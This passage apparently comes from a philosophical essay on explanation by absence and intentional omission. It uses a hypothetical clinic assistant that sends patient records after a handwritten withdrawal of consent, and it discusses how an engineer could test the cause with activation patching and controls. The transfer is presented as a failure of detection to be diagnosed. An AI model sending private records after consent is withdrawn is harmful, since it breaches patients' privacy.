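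Replacing the activation with 5 produces a refusal, so a strong enough signal at this point leads the network to refuse. This doesn't show that the network sent the file because it failed to detect the withdrawal. The value of 5 comes from harmful requests, and perhaps no withdrawal of consent, however legible, would raise the activation above 3, in which case the network would have sent the file even if it had detected the withdrawal. The value of 4.5 is better evidence because it comes from a file that differs only in how easy the withdrawal is to read. The average of 3 is less useful because it mixes files in which the network detected the withdrawal with files in which it didn't.

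Replacing an activation with zero can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose another activation stays near 6 for ordinary requests and drops when something is wrong. If the engineer replaces it with zero, the network refuses. She might think she had removed something that was keeping the network from refusing, when she had actually triggered the refusal by introducing a low value, which signals that something is wrong.

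The missing state may also be spread over several activations. Suppose the network refuses only if two activations add up to at least 4. Each is 1 for this file and averages 2.5 for harmful requests. Raising only one of them to 2.5 gives a total of 3.5, so the network still sends the file, but raising both gives 5, and it refuses. An engineer who tested one activation at a time would therefore not find the missing state.

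Two engineers who choose different baselines are asking different questions, like someone who compares Roger with Giles and someone who compares him with another sailor who got scurvy. Once they have stated their baselines, whether the network would have refused is a matter of fact and doesn't depend on either engineer's opinion. It is a mistake to report that a state was absent, or made no difference, without saying which value represented its presence or absence.

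### Omitting to intend

If a missing belief can't explain why the assistant sent the records, perhaps a missing intention to withhold them can. Sartorio's work on omissions seems to offer some support for this, since she explains certain failures to act by intentions that people didn't form.

Sartorio's main example, which she published in 2009 and Shepherd discusses in *Causalism and Intentional Omission*, is called Drowning Child. A child is drowning in a pond. A bystander could jump in and save him, but after thinking about it she chooses not to, and eats an ice cream instead. She has intentionally omitted to save the child. Sartorio rejects the obvious explanation, that the bystander formed an intention not to jump in and this intention caused the omission. She argues that the child died because the bystander didn't jump in, not because she ate an ice cream. Similarly, she thinks, the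 bystander didn't jump in because she omitted to intend to, and it seems irrelevant that she also formed the opposite intention.

But someone facing the other way, who does not know that a child is in the water, also fails to form an intention to jump in, and that person does not intentionally omit to save the child. Sartorio therefore adds that the omission to intend must itself be intentional. The bystander, by contrast, voluntarily failed to form the intention after considering the reasons for and against it.

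Clarke, in *Reply to Sartorio*, thinks it is a mistake to explain why one omission is intentional by appealing to another intentional omission. If the second needs a third to explain it, the explanation never ends, and if it doesn't, the first might not have needed the second. The bystander's deliberation isn't enough to make the omission intentional either, because people sometimes deliberate without making up their minds. Shepherd gives the example of someone watching basketball who wonders whether to fetch a beer and gets distracted before deciding. He never forms an intention to fetch one, but that omission isn't intentional.

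Clarke holds that an intentional omission requires an actual intention, which must cause some of what the person goes on to think or do. In his supporting case, Diana sees a drowning child and decides not to jump in. At that moment, a chip that scientists put in her brain takes over and causes everything she thinks and does next. By a fluke of its design, the chip would have stayed inactive if she had just decided to jump into water. Clarke judges that Diana does not intentionally omit to save the child, because her intention had no influence on what followed.

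Sartorio suggested that Diana's omission wasn't intentional because her not intending to jump didn't cause her not to jump. Clarke has a good answer. If Diana had intended to jump in, the chip would have stayed off and she would have jumped, so her lack of an intention made the sort of difference that is supposed to make absences causes. If such a lack ever causes an omission, it did so here, yet the omission wasn't intentional.

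Shepherd agrees with Clarke that an intentional omission requires an intention, but disagrees about the intention's role. Suppose Kevin normally wakes his wife from her nap at two o'clock, but one day decides not to and goes for a jog instead. He intentionally omitted to wake her, and whether his intention caused his next thought, about jogging, seems irrelevant. Shepherd thinks the intention matters because it changed what Kevin believed and wanted, which gave him a disposition not to wake her. If the question had come up again, those changes could have kept him from waking her.

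On either view, a system that can't form intentions can't omit anything intentionally. It omits to intend only in the sense that a stone beside the pond lacks an intention to save the child, and nobody thinks the stone's lack of intention explains the child's death. Sartorio's own account also excludes the stone, because it never deliberated. Bacchini (2018), in *Reconciling omissions and causalism*, considers the view that only agents can omit things, so that someone in a coma after a car crash is not omitting to go to work. Bernstein uses "omission" more broadly, for anything that doesn't occur, including rain. In that sense the assistant does omit to intend, but so does any inanimate object.

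A model is less like a stone if it writes out its reasoning and that text affects what it does. Such a model might consider holding back the file, list the reasons for and against, and then send it, which resembles deliberation much more than anything a stone does. The engineer can then look for an explanation in what the reasoning contained, or in a particular state that it failed to produce, without citing the absence of an intention that the model could never have formed. If some models do have states that work as intentions, the assumption that they can form none is false, and we can ask whether those states do what Clarke or Shepherd requires. *Evaluating action possibilities* (Kärki 2024) gives another account of intentional omission, which is based on metacognition and meant to apply to a variety of agents.

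Theories of omission are also a poor fit for refusals, because a refusal is text that the system produces. In one of Clarke's examples, Tom goes home to bed while his friends drink until dawn. He intentionally omits to join them in toasting the sunrise, and he is asleep when the sun comes up. An assistant that refuses is more like a child who holds still in a game. Holding still requires the child to control her muscles, so Shepherd accepts that she may be performing an action and omitting to move at the same time. The assistant's refusal likewise has ordinary causes. An engineer can trace them from one activation to the next and explain the refusal without mentioning anything the assistant omitted to intend.

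Whether the transfer is an action or an omission can depend on the surrounding software. In the current setup, the assistant writes a command to send the file. If the clinic's software instead sent every requested file after ten minutes unless the assistant wrote "hold", the same failure to register a withdrawal would lead to the same transfer without any command. Bernstein compares a case where a weapon goes off if someone presses a lever with one where it goes off if nobody does. The action explains the explosion in the first case just as well as the omission does in the second. In both versions of the clinic case, too, the useful question is why the assistant didn't register the withdrawal.

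### Claims that an engineer can test

Despite all of this, an explanation by absence can still work if it is about a particular state. For one of the 19 files sent while the state that registers withdrawals was inactive, the engineer might report that the assistant wrote the command to send the file because that state didn't reach the level it reaches when somebody types out the same withdrawal. This explanation identifies the output, the missing state and the baseline without mentioning belief or intention.

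An explanation by absence can also turn out to be false. Lavelle and colleagues imagine that Smith dies on an expedition, apparently because he omitted to get inoculated. If Jones was inoculated and died too, we should be less confident that the omission explains Smith's death. Smith's case can't be repeated, but the engineer can run hers again. She leaves the handwriting as it is, raises the state to its level for the typed version, and reads the network's output before any filter changes it. As a control, she makes a random change of the same size.

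Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assistant now refuses to send 15 of the 19 files, and that the random change never makes it refuse. The missing state explains those 15 transfers but is not enough to explain the other four, which went out even with the state at its usual level. Something else may also have been missing in those four, or something in the request may have outweighed the withdrawal, as in the four runs where the state was active from the start. The clinic could probably have prevented the 15 transfers by having staff type out handwritten withdrawals, but to prevent the remaining eight it would have to change how the assistant acts on what it registers.
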